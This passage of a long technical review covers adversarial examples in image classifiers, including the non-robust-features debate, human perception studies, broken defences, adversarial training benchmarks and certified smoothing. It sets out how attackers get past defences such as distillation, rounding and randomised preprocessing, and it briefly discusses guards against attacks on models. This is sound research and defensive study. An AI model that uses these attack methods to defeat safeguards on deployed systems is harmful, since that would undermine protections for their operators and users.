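These results provide little information about what an attack costs in practice. Vassilev acknowledges that his proof does not give attackers a method for finding a prompt that works. He recommends constant searching for new attacks, frequent updates and plans for quick recovery, to make a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford. This may well be good advice, but it rests on experience with attacks rather than on the proof. Amer and colleagues show that even for an undecidable policy, some guard blocks all forbidden outputs while wrongly blocking an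 arbitrarily small share of ordinary ones. They also derive a minimum expected loss from attackers that holds however low the guard's average error is. If attackers make a share α of all requests, succeed with probability σ and cause a loss of at least λ each time, the expected loss per request is at least ασλ. With one request in a thousand from an attacker, a success rate of 10 per cent and a loss of $1 million, that comes to $100 per request. The theorem does not supply any of these three numbers, and σ has to be measured by testing the guard against people trying to defeat it.

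## Experiments that test the explanations, on machines and on people

Tsipras and colleagues proved, for an invented task, that a classifier can gain accuracy but become easy to attack by relying on many weak patterns. A year later, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, a group that included some of the same researchers, looked for such patterns in photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), they argued that ordinary image datasets are full of these patterns and that standard attacks work by reversing them.

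### Patterns that predict well but mean nothing to people

A classifier trained only for accuracy will use anything that helps it predict the label. It will use a faint texture as readily as ears and a tail if they predict "cat" equally well. If a tiny change can reverse the texture, an attacker can change the label while leaving the ears and tail in place. The hypothesis also explains transfer, because networks that learn from similar photographs are likely to pick up similar textures.

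Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

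Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which each class follows a bell curve. Suppose an input has two numbers. The first averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate classifier weights each number by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40, and it is right 98.7 per cent of the time. An attacker who shifts the second number by 0.2 towards the wrong class cuts its accuracy to 9 per cent. A shift of 0.2 looks small next to the first number, but it is four standard deviations of the second. The attacker's measure of distance treats both numbers alike, even though the second varies much less. They therefore call adversarial examples a human phenomenon, because people chose the measure by which the change counts as small.

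### Two altered training sets

To test the hypothesis on real images, Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They started with an adversarially trained network, which they assumed relied mainly on robust features. For each training photograph, they recorded the activity in the network's last layer before the output. They then picked another photograph at random, adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activity, and gave the result the first photograph's label. Because the second photograph was chosen at random, any patterns in it that did not affect this activity were useless for predicting the new label.

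They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without attacks, and tested it on the original test photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the source. The bounds in the table are Euclidean lengths, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with changes up to 0.25 | Accuracy with changes up to 0.5 |
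|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

The third network differed from an ordinary one only in its training data, so the usual design and training procedure don't produce the usual fragility on every dataset. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered its accuracy by no more than 2 per cent. It was still much less robust than the network used to build its training images, and building them required a network already hardened by adversarial training.

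The second training set keeps only the non-robust features. To make it, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class for every training image, such as "dog" for a photograph of a deer. They changed the image by at most 0.5 in length so that an ordinary network gave it the new label, then filed it under that label. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over the 3,072 values moves each by about 2.3 steps out of 255, and a person still sees a deer with the wrong label. In one version they picked the new class at random. In the other they always used the next class on the list, so every deer became a "dog" and every dog a "frog".

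Networks trained only on these images were then tested on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. They classified 63.3 per cent correctly after training on the random version and 43.7 per cent after training on the fixed version, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On a part of ImageNet grouped into nine broad kinds of animal, the figures were 87.9 and 64.4 per cent.

The fixed version gives stronger evidence, although its scores were lower. A network that learned only from what people can see in those images would call dogs frogs. The network instead labelled many dogs correctly, so it must have learned from the tiny changes that had made an earlier network classify photographs of deer as dogs. Those changes therefore carry real information about dogs.

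Ilyas and colleagues also trained networks of five designs on the fixed version, which they had made with a network called ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five designs is a small sample, but one would expect this pattern if transfer comes from shared features.

### The replies

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with its authors' replies. They disagreed over how to interpret the results, but the overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), mentions no failed replications. Preetum Nakkiran and Gabriel Goh, who were both sceptical at first, each replicated the mislabelled-image experiment.

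Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the random version also contained faint traces of robust features. Before the attack, a robust feature has no relation to the randomly chosen label. The attack pushes it slightly towards that label, too little for a person to see but possibly enough for a network to learn from. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features, and it reached 23.5 per cent on the random version. He compares this with 88 per cent, but that figure is for the ImageNet animals, and the matching figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3 per cent. On the fixed version his classifier scored 6.81 per cent, worse than guessing, so he found no leakage there and thought it plausible that networks learned mainly from non-robust features.

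A network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network briefly, until it was 63.1 per cent accurate, and collected the 18,768 training photographs that it got wrong. He then trained a second network on only these photographs, unaltered and with the first network's wrong labels, and it scored 49.7 per cent on the real test. He also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled an 8. A new network trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels read digits with 91 per cent accuracy. Wallace concluded that the labels carry information about the network that assigned them, a process known as distillation.

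The original authors accept this description but say it supports their view. If a half-trained network has learned that green backgrounds go with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog", and a second network can learn the same association from that mistake. The association helps on the test only because it holds for real frogs. They argue that adversarial examples, likewise, can teach a network about real photographs only if they contain features that are useful on those photographs.

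*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) posed the most serious challenge by building adversarial examples that contain no such features. Nakkiran's attack looks for a change that makes one network give the wrong label while ten others, trained separately on the same task, still give the right one. He then repeated the fixed-label experiment with these examples. In the table, "visible class" is the share of test images that the newly trained network labelled as if it had learned from the visible content of its training images. For example, it would label a dog "frog" because the training images that showed dogs were labelled "frog".

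| Attack | Fools its own target | Fools a new network | After training on the examples: correct class | After training on the examples: visible class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, bound on each value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, bound on each value | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, bound on length | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, bound on length | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

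Nakkiran's examples fool their target almost every time, but they hardly transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about the real classes. They exploit quirks of a single trained network, which is what "bugs" means in this debate. His results for the standard attacks only partly support the original paper's claim that networks trained on the fixed version learn more from the non-robust features than from the visible ones. The claim held when he bounded the length of the perturbation, but when he bounded the change to each value, the network learned more from the visible features, by 40.4 to 23.7 per cent.

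Nakkiran also built an artificial task with no fragile patterns. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little random noise in the pixels, and a tenth of them have the wrong label. On a brightness scale from −1 to +1, a simple linear rule can still classify the images correctly when each pixel changes by up to 0.9. He trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. To fit the wrong labels, a network's output must change steeply between very similar images, the same effect Bubeck and Sellke's theorem describes.

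Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had claimed only that repairing the bugs would leave the useful but fragile features in place, not that adversarial examples cannot be bugs or that the data alone are to blame. That claim is narrower than their original title suggests, and Nakkiran's results don't contradict it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction between bugs and features. It calls examples that don't work by adding or removing features of the data "adversarial bugs", and notes that the 2019 theory doesn't address them.

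Nakkiran also argued that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty. For any robust feature, one can construct a fragile one that gives the same values on all real images, so every data set has non-robust features by definition. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition includes some artificial cases, such as a robust feature with a useless fragile one mixed in. They answer that their experiment excludes these cases, because in the fixed version the robust part of such a mixture would point to the wrong class. The case for non-robust features therefore depends much more on the experiments than on the formal definition.

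### How much of image space a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues look for the cause of adversarial examples in the shape of the set of images that a network accepts. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images to which the network gives that label with more than 90 per cent confidence. To sample from it, they start with random noise and change the pixels step by step to raise the network's confidence in, say, "cat", keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1 and stopping when confidence passes 90 per cent. For an ordinary network, nearly all the resulting images still look like noise to a person.

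They measured the dimension of the set in two ways. The participation ratio starts from the variance of the samples, λ, along each of a set of independent directions:

(sum of all λ)² / (sum of all λ²).

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. With variances of 4, 1 and 1 it is 36/18 = 2, because one direction dominates. The second measure uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours to estimate how many independent ways there are to move within the set. It underestimates this number unless the number of samples is enormous.

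An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 94.78 per cent but a robust accuracy of zero. The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for this network and about 10 for real photographs of one class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The paper's headline comparison, 3,060 against 20, combines results from the two methods, but the gap is very large with either method.

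CLIP, a model that matches images to written descriptions, gave similar results. The images it matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" had a participation ratio above 135,000 out of 150,528, and so did the images it matched to a string of random letters.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the difference between networks and people. If a network's output varies continuously, a small enough change in any direction leaves its confidence above 90 per cent, so strictly speaking the set of images above that threshold always has all 3,072 dimensions. The set of images that a person would call a cat must also have 3,072 dimensions, since a cat with faint noise on every pixel is still a cat. Photographs of cats are a much smaller set, so a fairer comparison would need samples of everything people accept as a cat. Even so, people would not accept the noise images that the network confidently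 labels "cat".

To show why a high dimension might make attacks easy, Salvatore and colleagues analysed an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a cube with D. The expected squared distance from a random point to its surface is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is a kind of average radius. Two random points in the cube differ by 1/6 in each squared coordinate, and the first term adds this up over the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In the other directions, the ellipsoid's own size makes up some or all of the gap. In simulations with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids of low dimension to about 50 for those of full dimension. The usual test for CIFAR-10 lets each value move by 8 out of 255, which allows a squared length of only about 3. The model therefore gives the right direction of the effect but doesn't get close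 to the distances that real attacks need.

The main evidence is a comparison of 18 networks with robust accuracies from 0 to about 71 per cent. The more robust networks had sets of lower dimension. The most robust had participation ratios of around 250, still far above the 10 or so for photographs. In a few classes the ratio fell further, to 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer in one network, and some of the images sampled from those classes began to look like the animals. Random noise was also further from the sets of the more robust networks.

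A correlation of this kind can't show that the high dimension causes the weakness. Adversarial training, for example, might lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy through separate mechanisms. None of the 18 networks had been trained to reduce the dimension. A direct test would train a network to reduce only the dimension and measure whether robust accuracy rose. The fixed threshold of 90 per cent confidence may also distort the comparison. Robust networks are typically only 60 to 70 per cent confident about photographs that they classify correctly, whereas ordinary networks often exceed 95 per cent. The threshold therefore selects a more extreme set of images from a robust network, which might by itself lower the measured dimension.

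The two measurements, dimension and distance from noise, are also partly dependent on each other. Every search starts from noise that varies in all 3,072 directions. If a network becomes confident after a very small change, the samples keep almost all of the noise's dimensions, so a high participation ratio largely reflects how little change was needed.

### Changing the number of pixels

The number of pixels is easier to test than the dimension of a network's sets, because an experimenter can vary it directly. Shafahi and colleagues varied it by copying each pixel of small images into a block, but their results were inconclusive. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared shrunken photographs with larger versions and found that some attacks became easier at higher resolution, including attacks on networks built to resist them.

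But shrinking a photograph removes fine detail as well as pixels, and one would expect many non-robust features to be in the fine detail. The result therefore fits the hypothesis of Ilyas and colleagues as well as it fits a geometric explanation.

### Whether people are fooled

If adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the class, people might be sensitive to some of them too. This is hard to test because researchers can't compute the gradient of a brain. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, relied on transfer. They made images that fooled ten networks at once, hoping the images would also affect people. They also added a layer in front of the networks to blur each image towards its edges, as the eye does.

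The experiment used three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. Each of the 38 subjects saw an image for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by a rapid series of black-and-white patterns to cut short further processing. The subject then pressed one of two buttons to classify the image. Some images were unaltered. The adversarial images had a plainly visible change, of up to 32 out of 255 in each pixel value, designed to make the networks mistake one class for the other, such as a cat for a dog. A third group served as a control. These images had the same kind of change, but it was turned upside down before it was added, so that it damaged the picture about as much but no longer lined up with it. The table shows how many subjects were less accurate on the adversarial images than on each of the other two kinds.

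| Pair | Less accurate than on unaltered images | Less accurate than with the change upside down | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 29 | 22 | 35 |
| Spiders and snakes | 19 | 16 | 24 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 21 | 23 | 32 |

If the changes had no effect, about half the subjects in each row would do worse by chance. The actual majorities are larger, but not overwhelming. Averaged over all trials, the difference from the upside-down control was highly significant for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). For cats and dogs, more people did worse relative to the unaltered images than relative to the control, so part of the effect probably came from the loss of picture quality.

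In another test, neither button was correct. A subject might see an airplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and have to answer "cat" or "dog". People chose the class the attackers intended significantly more than half the time in all three pairs. The effect was significant among the quickest answers but not among the slowest.

This is good evidence that human vision picks up something in the changes, but it doesn't show that anyone mistook an airplane for a dog. Subjects had to press a button even if they saw an airplane or saw nothing clearly, and a hint of fur could sway their choice. The networks could have chosen any label, and they often gave the wrong one with high confidence. People generally identified the altered images correctly when they had unlimited time.

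Five years later, a larger team that included all seven researchers from that study returned to the question. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report that subtle changes to an image can influence people's perception as well as a network's. They contrast a network that confidently labels an elephant "clock" with a person who might dismiss the same change as a flaw in the image. The change can still influence people, because it can shift a close decision without making an elephant look like a clock.

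*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested whether people can predict how a machine will label an image. People's guesses agreed reliably with the machine's labels for several kinds of image, including altered digits, natural photographs, 3D objects and patterns resembling television static. Zhou and Firestone inferred that people and networks use some of the same features, or at least can do so. But people who correctly guess that a machine will label a striped pattern a school bus are not mistaking the pattern for a bus themselves.

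The choice of answers may also explain much of the agreement. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that agreement was weak and varied widely between people and between images. With only a few answers to choose from, subjects seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Five further experiments varied the images, the possible answers, the method of attack and the network's training data. Agreement fell almost to chance when these factors were controlled. Even when several networks confidently gave an image the same label, people seldom chose that label, especially if the other answers shared the image's superficial features.

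### How specific the weakness is to learned models

Elsayed and colleagues made the fairest comparison between people and networks, because they tested both on the same images without knowing in advance how either worked. They designed the attack without using the two networks they tested, and the images fooled these networks between 57 and 89 per cent of the time, even though one had had adversarial training. People who saw the images for a fraction of a second became somewhat less accurate, but those with time to look generally identified them correctly.

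This comparison still favours people, because the attackers had designed the images on networks. Elsayed and colleagues suggest two reasons why unhurried people resist the attacks. The brain's feedback connections, which need time to act and which these networks lack, may make people more robust. Or people may be just as vulnerable, but to attacks that nobody has found, because attacks designed on networks of this kind don't carry over to them. A better model of human vision might produce stronger attacks on people. Unhurried people also can't be wrong in this experiment, or in most others, because the correct label is defined as the one they give.

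Learned models contrast more clearly with programs that people write. For Nakkiran's black and white images, a programmer could write a rule that compares the average brightness with mid-grey, and small changes would never fool it. Small changes did fool the deep network on the same task and images, because it had fitted mistakes in its training data. Nobody has such a rule for recognising dogs, so people train networks to do it, and in practice they usually have to choose between a fragile classifier and no classifier at all.

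Of the explanations, non-robust features have the strongest experimental support, at least for standard attacks on ordinary networks. The others give no reason to expect that a network could learn to recognise real dogs from slightly altered pictures of deer. If the alterations were only accidents of overfitting or geometry, a new network would learn nothing from them, as happened with Nakkiran's examples. His experiments show that overfitting also produces adversarial examples, but these hardly transfer to other networks, so they are less useful to an attacker who can't see inside the target.

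Geometry may well determine roughly how severe the problem is, since more pixels make attacks easier. It can't be the whole cause, because Salvatore and colleagues' 18 networks all classified images of the same size but differed enormously in robust accuracy. The linear argument explains why a single gradient step so often works. However, Ilyas and colleagues point out that some adversarial examples lie where a network is far from linear, and that less linear networks have not proved more robust.

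If non-robust features are the main cause, a defence has to keep a network from using patterns that help it classify ordinary photographs. Adversarial training did this in the CIFAR-10 experiment, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by more than four percentage points.

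## Experiments with defences

Researchers test a defence by attacking the defended model and measuring its robust accuracy. A high figure may mean that the model is robust, or only that the attacks were weak. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that an attacker needs only one successful method to show that a defence fails, while a defender has to show that no method can succeed.

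### Defensive distillation

Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and other researchers proposed one of the best-known early defences, defensive distillation, in 2015. It changes the last step of a classifier, which turns a raw score z for each class into a probability:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (the sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all classes).

The temperature, T, is normally 1, and raising it makes a network's output probabilities more even. The developer trains one network at a high temperature, trains a second at the same temperature to reproduce the first one's probabilities, and then sets T back to 1 before using the second network. In a test on handwritten digits, this cut an existing attack's success rate from about 95 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

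An example with two classes shows why. Suppose that a network trained at T = 100 gives the correct class a score 500 higher than the other. During training the difference is divided by 100, so the correct class gets a probability of 99.3 per cent. When T is reset to 1, the other class's probability falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers stores as zero. A small change to a pixel then leaves both computed probabilities unchanged, so the computed gradient is zero and gives an attacker no direction to follow. But resetting T doesn't move the boundary between the classes, because it lies where the two scores are equal.

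Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke the defence in 2016 by working with the raw scores, whose slopes don't vanish. For a target class t, they looked for a change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(0, largest other score − z_t).

The second term is zero once the target class has the highest score, and c sets the term's weight. The attack succeeded on every image they tried, whether or not the network was trained with distillation, and they concluded that distillation added little robustness.

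Researchers call this kind of failure gradient masking. Goodfellow says such a defence denies the attacker a useful gradient without making the decision boundary secure. Adversarial examples made for a different, undefended model often still fool the defended one, because the attacker doesn't need the hidden gradient to make them.

### Nine defences from one conference

To find out how common distillation's problem was among other defences, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers accepted for the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the model, and none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on hidden gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits the original papers had set.

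Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which a defence hides the gradient. It can include a step that has no useful slope, such as rounding. If a program reduces each pixel from 256 levels of brightness to eight, a tiny change to a pixel usually does nothing, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. A slightly larger change can still push the value to the next level. A defence can also change each input at random, so that the slope computed for one run is wrong for the next. Finally, it can pass the image through another network many times before classifying it, and over so many steps the slopes shrink towards zero or become extremely large.

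Attackers can get around each of these defences. For rounding and similar steps, the attacker runs the full defended model but leaves the step out when computing gradients. This works because the step is designed to return nearly the same image it receives, so the undefended classifier's gradients are roughly right, and the errors tend to average out over many small moves. Against randomness, the attacker averages the gradients over many random draws, the method used earlier to make a classifier mistake a printed turtle for a rifle from many angles. Against long calculations, the attacker can again substitute a simpler step when computing gradients, or describe the image by a different set of numbers for which the gradients are usable.

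The table gives four of the results. The first and last defences were tested on CIFAR-10 and the other two on ImageNet.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack in the original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding each pixel as a row of ones and zeros, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | over 60% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
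| Moving the image towards more probable ones with a second network | 46% | 9% |

With ten levels, the pixel encoding turns a brightness of 0.66 into 1111110000. Its inventors hoped that the jumps between levels would make the network less linear. Adding the encoding to adversarial training instead made the network easier to attack, since adversarial training alone kept a higher accuracy, about 50 per cent, at the same bound. The network with the encoding had trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that attack.

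In the original paper, examples made for a different network had cut accuracy to 67 per cent, while the direct attack, with full knowledge of the defence, had left it at 80. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so the direct attack must have been failing for some reason other than robustness. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of this problem. One large step may work better than many small ones, or random guessing may find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed. Another sign is that an attack with no limit on the size of the change sometimes fails, when it should always succeed because the attacker can replace the whole picture.

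Nine papers are a small sample, but all had passed review at one leading conference, and their claims had been public for only a few months.

### What adaptive attacks changed

After these results, surviving the standard attacks was no longer strong evidence that a defence worked. Athalye and colleagues ask defenders to finish the design before attacking it with full knowledge of how it works, and to repeat the test if they later change the design. Defenders should also combine attacks image by image, counting an image as a failure if any attack on it succeeds. If three attacks each fool the model on 40 per cent of the images, but not the same ones, its accuracy under attack is lower than 60 per cent, because a real attacker can try all three on every image. A test should not cap the attacker's computing time at a convenient level either, because a defence does not become more robust by making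 each attack take ten seconds instead of one.

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and two teams attacking the same defence may get different results, which makes defences hard to rank. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that opened in 2020, instead uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which doesn't use the gradient. Because these attacks aren't adapted to each defence, RobustBench only accepts models that have usable gradients, give the same output for the same input and contain no optimisation loop. These rules exclude the three kinds of gradient hiding found in 2018. RobustBench also accepts results of adaptive attacks from outside researchers.

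The leaderboard showed that claims about defences were still exaggerated. In late 2020 it listed four published defences that classified 89 to 94 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly but less than 2 per cent under attack.

### Adversarial training

Of the nine defences in the 2018 review, the two that did not hide their gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had proposed the idea in 2014. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it the form that most later work uses, in which training solves this problem:

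minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with no value of δ larger than ε.

The inner part is the attack. For each image x with label y, it finds the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part is the defence, which chooses the weights θ to make that worst loss small on average. Ordinary training is the same problem with δ fixed at zero.

Neither part has an exact solution for a deep network, so the training program alternates between them. It gives each image in a batch a random change within the bound, then attacks it with many small gradient steps, as Kurakin and colleagues did. A common version for CIFAR-10 uses ten steps of 2/255 and a bound of 8/255. The program then adjusts the weights once, using the altered images with their original labels, and repeats the process on the next batch, attacking the updated network.

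The ten steps account for most of the computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation for one round of adversarial training at nine times that for an ordinary round. Versions that need less computation have done worse. One of the nine defences reused examples made for an earlier network and made new ones in a single step. It kept 15 per cent accuracy at a bound of 0.015, while the method of Madry and colleagues kept more than 70 per cent.

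Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims of Madry and colleagues, whom they praised for checking for every sign of a hidden gradient. But they noted that the method was hard to apply to ImageNet and that training against one measure of distance gives only limited protection against attacks that use another.

### The record on RobustBench

The table compares early and recent results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, at the usual bound of 8/255.

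| Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Amini and colleagues, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks the last of these first on the leaderboard and reports that the newest entry there dates from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which appeared a month earlier, ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first. The disagreement matters little, because the top two entries share the same underlying network. After eight years, the best classifier still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack.

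Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, added a filter to the finished network. The filter replaces any internal value that is close to its average over the training set with that average. They reason that small variations around the average carry little information about the picture but give an attacker something to exploit. Within that range the filter's output is constant, so its slope is zero, which is why they had to add it after training. This flat step resembles the ones that misled attackers in 2018. An attack designed around the filter might therefore remove some of the 1.57 points it added, but the other 73.71 don't depend on it.

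Progress has been slower on harder datasets. The best network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, is 75.13 per cent accurate without attack and 44.78 per cent accurate under attack. The best on ImageNet is 78.80 per cent accurate without attack and 62.12 per cent under attack, but the limit on the size of the attacker's changes is half as large.

Papers on defences seldom report how accurate the same network would have been without the defence. Bunzel compared 184 robust networks with ordinary ones. On average, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.47 on CIFAR-100 and 8.52 on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches alone, the average drop on CIFAR-100 is 13.96 points, and the other two averages hardly change. The averages include many old networks,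 and the loss on CIFAR-10 has since shrunk. The most robust CIFAR-10 network is still 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, which scores 99.5 per cent.

Tsipras and colleagues had proved that such a conflict is unavoidable on one invented task. The leaderboard can't show whether it is unavoidable on photographs, but both accuracies have risen since 2018, so the early networks were far from any such limit.

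Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Goodfellow suggests choosing the model that does best on ordinary and adversarial inputs mixed in the expected proportion. If all errors are equally serious and the best ordinary classifier fails on every attacked image, the 2018 network becomes the better choice once about 22 per cent of inputs are adversarial, and the current record holder once about 7 per cent are. Few systems face attacks that often, so a developer would more likely adopt the defence because some errors are much more serious than others.

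### How far more computing could go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether the remaining gap is just a matter of scale. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million adjustable numbers on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, made by programs that had learned to imitate CIFAR-10. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. Another version of the formula lets B and E depend on how closely the artificial images resemble real ones.

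The formula suggested that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with less than a third as many adjustable numbers, trained with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59 per cent under attack, compared with the previous record of 70.69 per cent. The study's largest network learned from 300 million different artificial images, 6,000 times as many as CIFAR-10 provides for training, and set the record of 73.71 per cent. The need for so much data is consistent with the proof by Schmidt and colleagues that robustness can require far more examples than ordinary accuracy.

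It also predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90 per cent, even with unlimited computing and perfect artificial images. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. The record network had used a little over 10²¹. An extrapolation over nearly nine powers of ten could easily be wrong by a large factor, but even then the computation would be out of reach. A better training method could change the formula itself.

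To see why accuracy might stop at 90 per cent, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. On average, they labelled about 64 per cent of them correctly. If people labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46 per cent. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original class. In 39 per cent of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, because the attack had made a picture of a horse, for example, look like something else.

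This is more a flaw in the test than an excuse for the networks, because a bound of 8/255 apparently allows changes large enough to make the original label wrong for about 7 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. A large gap remains when those images are removed, with the network scoring 79.49 per cent and people about 96 per cent. The human figures come from three people who knew the purpose of the study, and Bartoldson and colleagues point out that nobody had designed the attack to fool people. The close match with the predicted ceiling may be partly luck. But the kind of image they found makes sense, because an attacker who can't exploit meaningless patterns has to change what the picture shows.

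### Guarantees from random noise

The experiments described so far test defences against attacks that people have tried. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that changing an input by less than a stated amount cannot alter the label the model gives it. The most widely used method for certifying large networks is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues put into its standard form in 2019.

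The developer makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and has an ordinary classifier label them all. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. If the most common label has probability p, no change with a Euclidean length below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can replace it. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a bell curve has a share p of its area.

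If σ = 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and 90 per cent of the noisy copies are labelled "cat", the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The proof uses the arrangement of labels that would help an attacker most, in which a flat boundary 1.28 standard deviations from the image separates "cat" from a single other class. If the attacker moves the image 0.3 towards the boundary, the remaining distance is 0.34, or 0.68 standard deviations, and about 75 per cent of the copies are still labelled "cat". The share falls to half only when the attacker has moved the image by 0.64, and in any other arrangement the move must be at least as large.

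A radius of 0.64 allows a change of only about 3 steps out of 255 in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, if the change is spread evenly. The usual bound of 8 steps corresponds to a length of 1.74, and to certify that length at the same noise level, the classifier would have to give the same answer on about 99.97 per cent of the noisy copies. More noise would enlarge the radius, but σ = 0.5 is already half the full range of brightness, and a classifier has trouble recognising images with much more noise than that. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label against changes of length 0.5 for 49 per cent of images.

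The developer also has to estimate p from a finite number of copies. Even if all of 10,000 copies get the same label, the developer can be 99.9 per cent confident only that p is above 0.9993, which limits the radius to about 1.6. Each prediction requires thousands of runs of the network. Unlike any result on RobustBench, the guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It doesn't cover changes larger than the radius, or stickers on a sign, and it ensures only that the label is stable, not that it is correct.

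### Whether capability brings robustness

Improving a model's accuracy does not necessarily protect it from attack, although one might expect a model that understood its task well enough to stop making absurd mistakes. The undefended network on RobustBench is more accurate than any of the defended ones in the table, yet it gets nothing right under attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, notes that an attacker can often reduce even a model that is more accurate than people to random guessing, and treats robustness as a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance".

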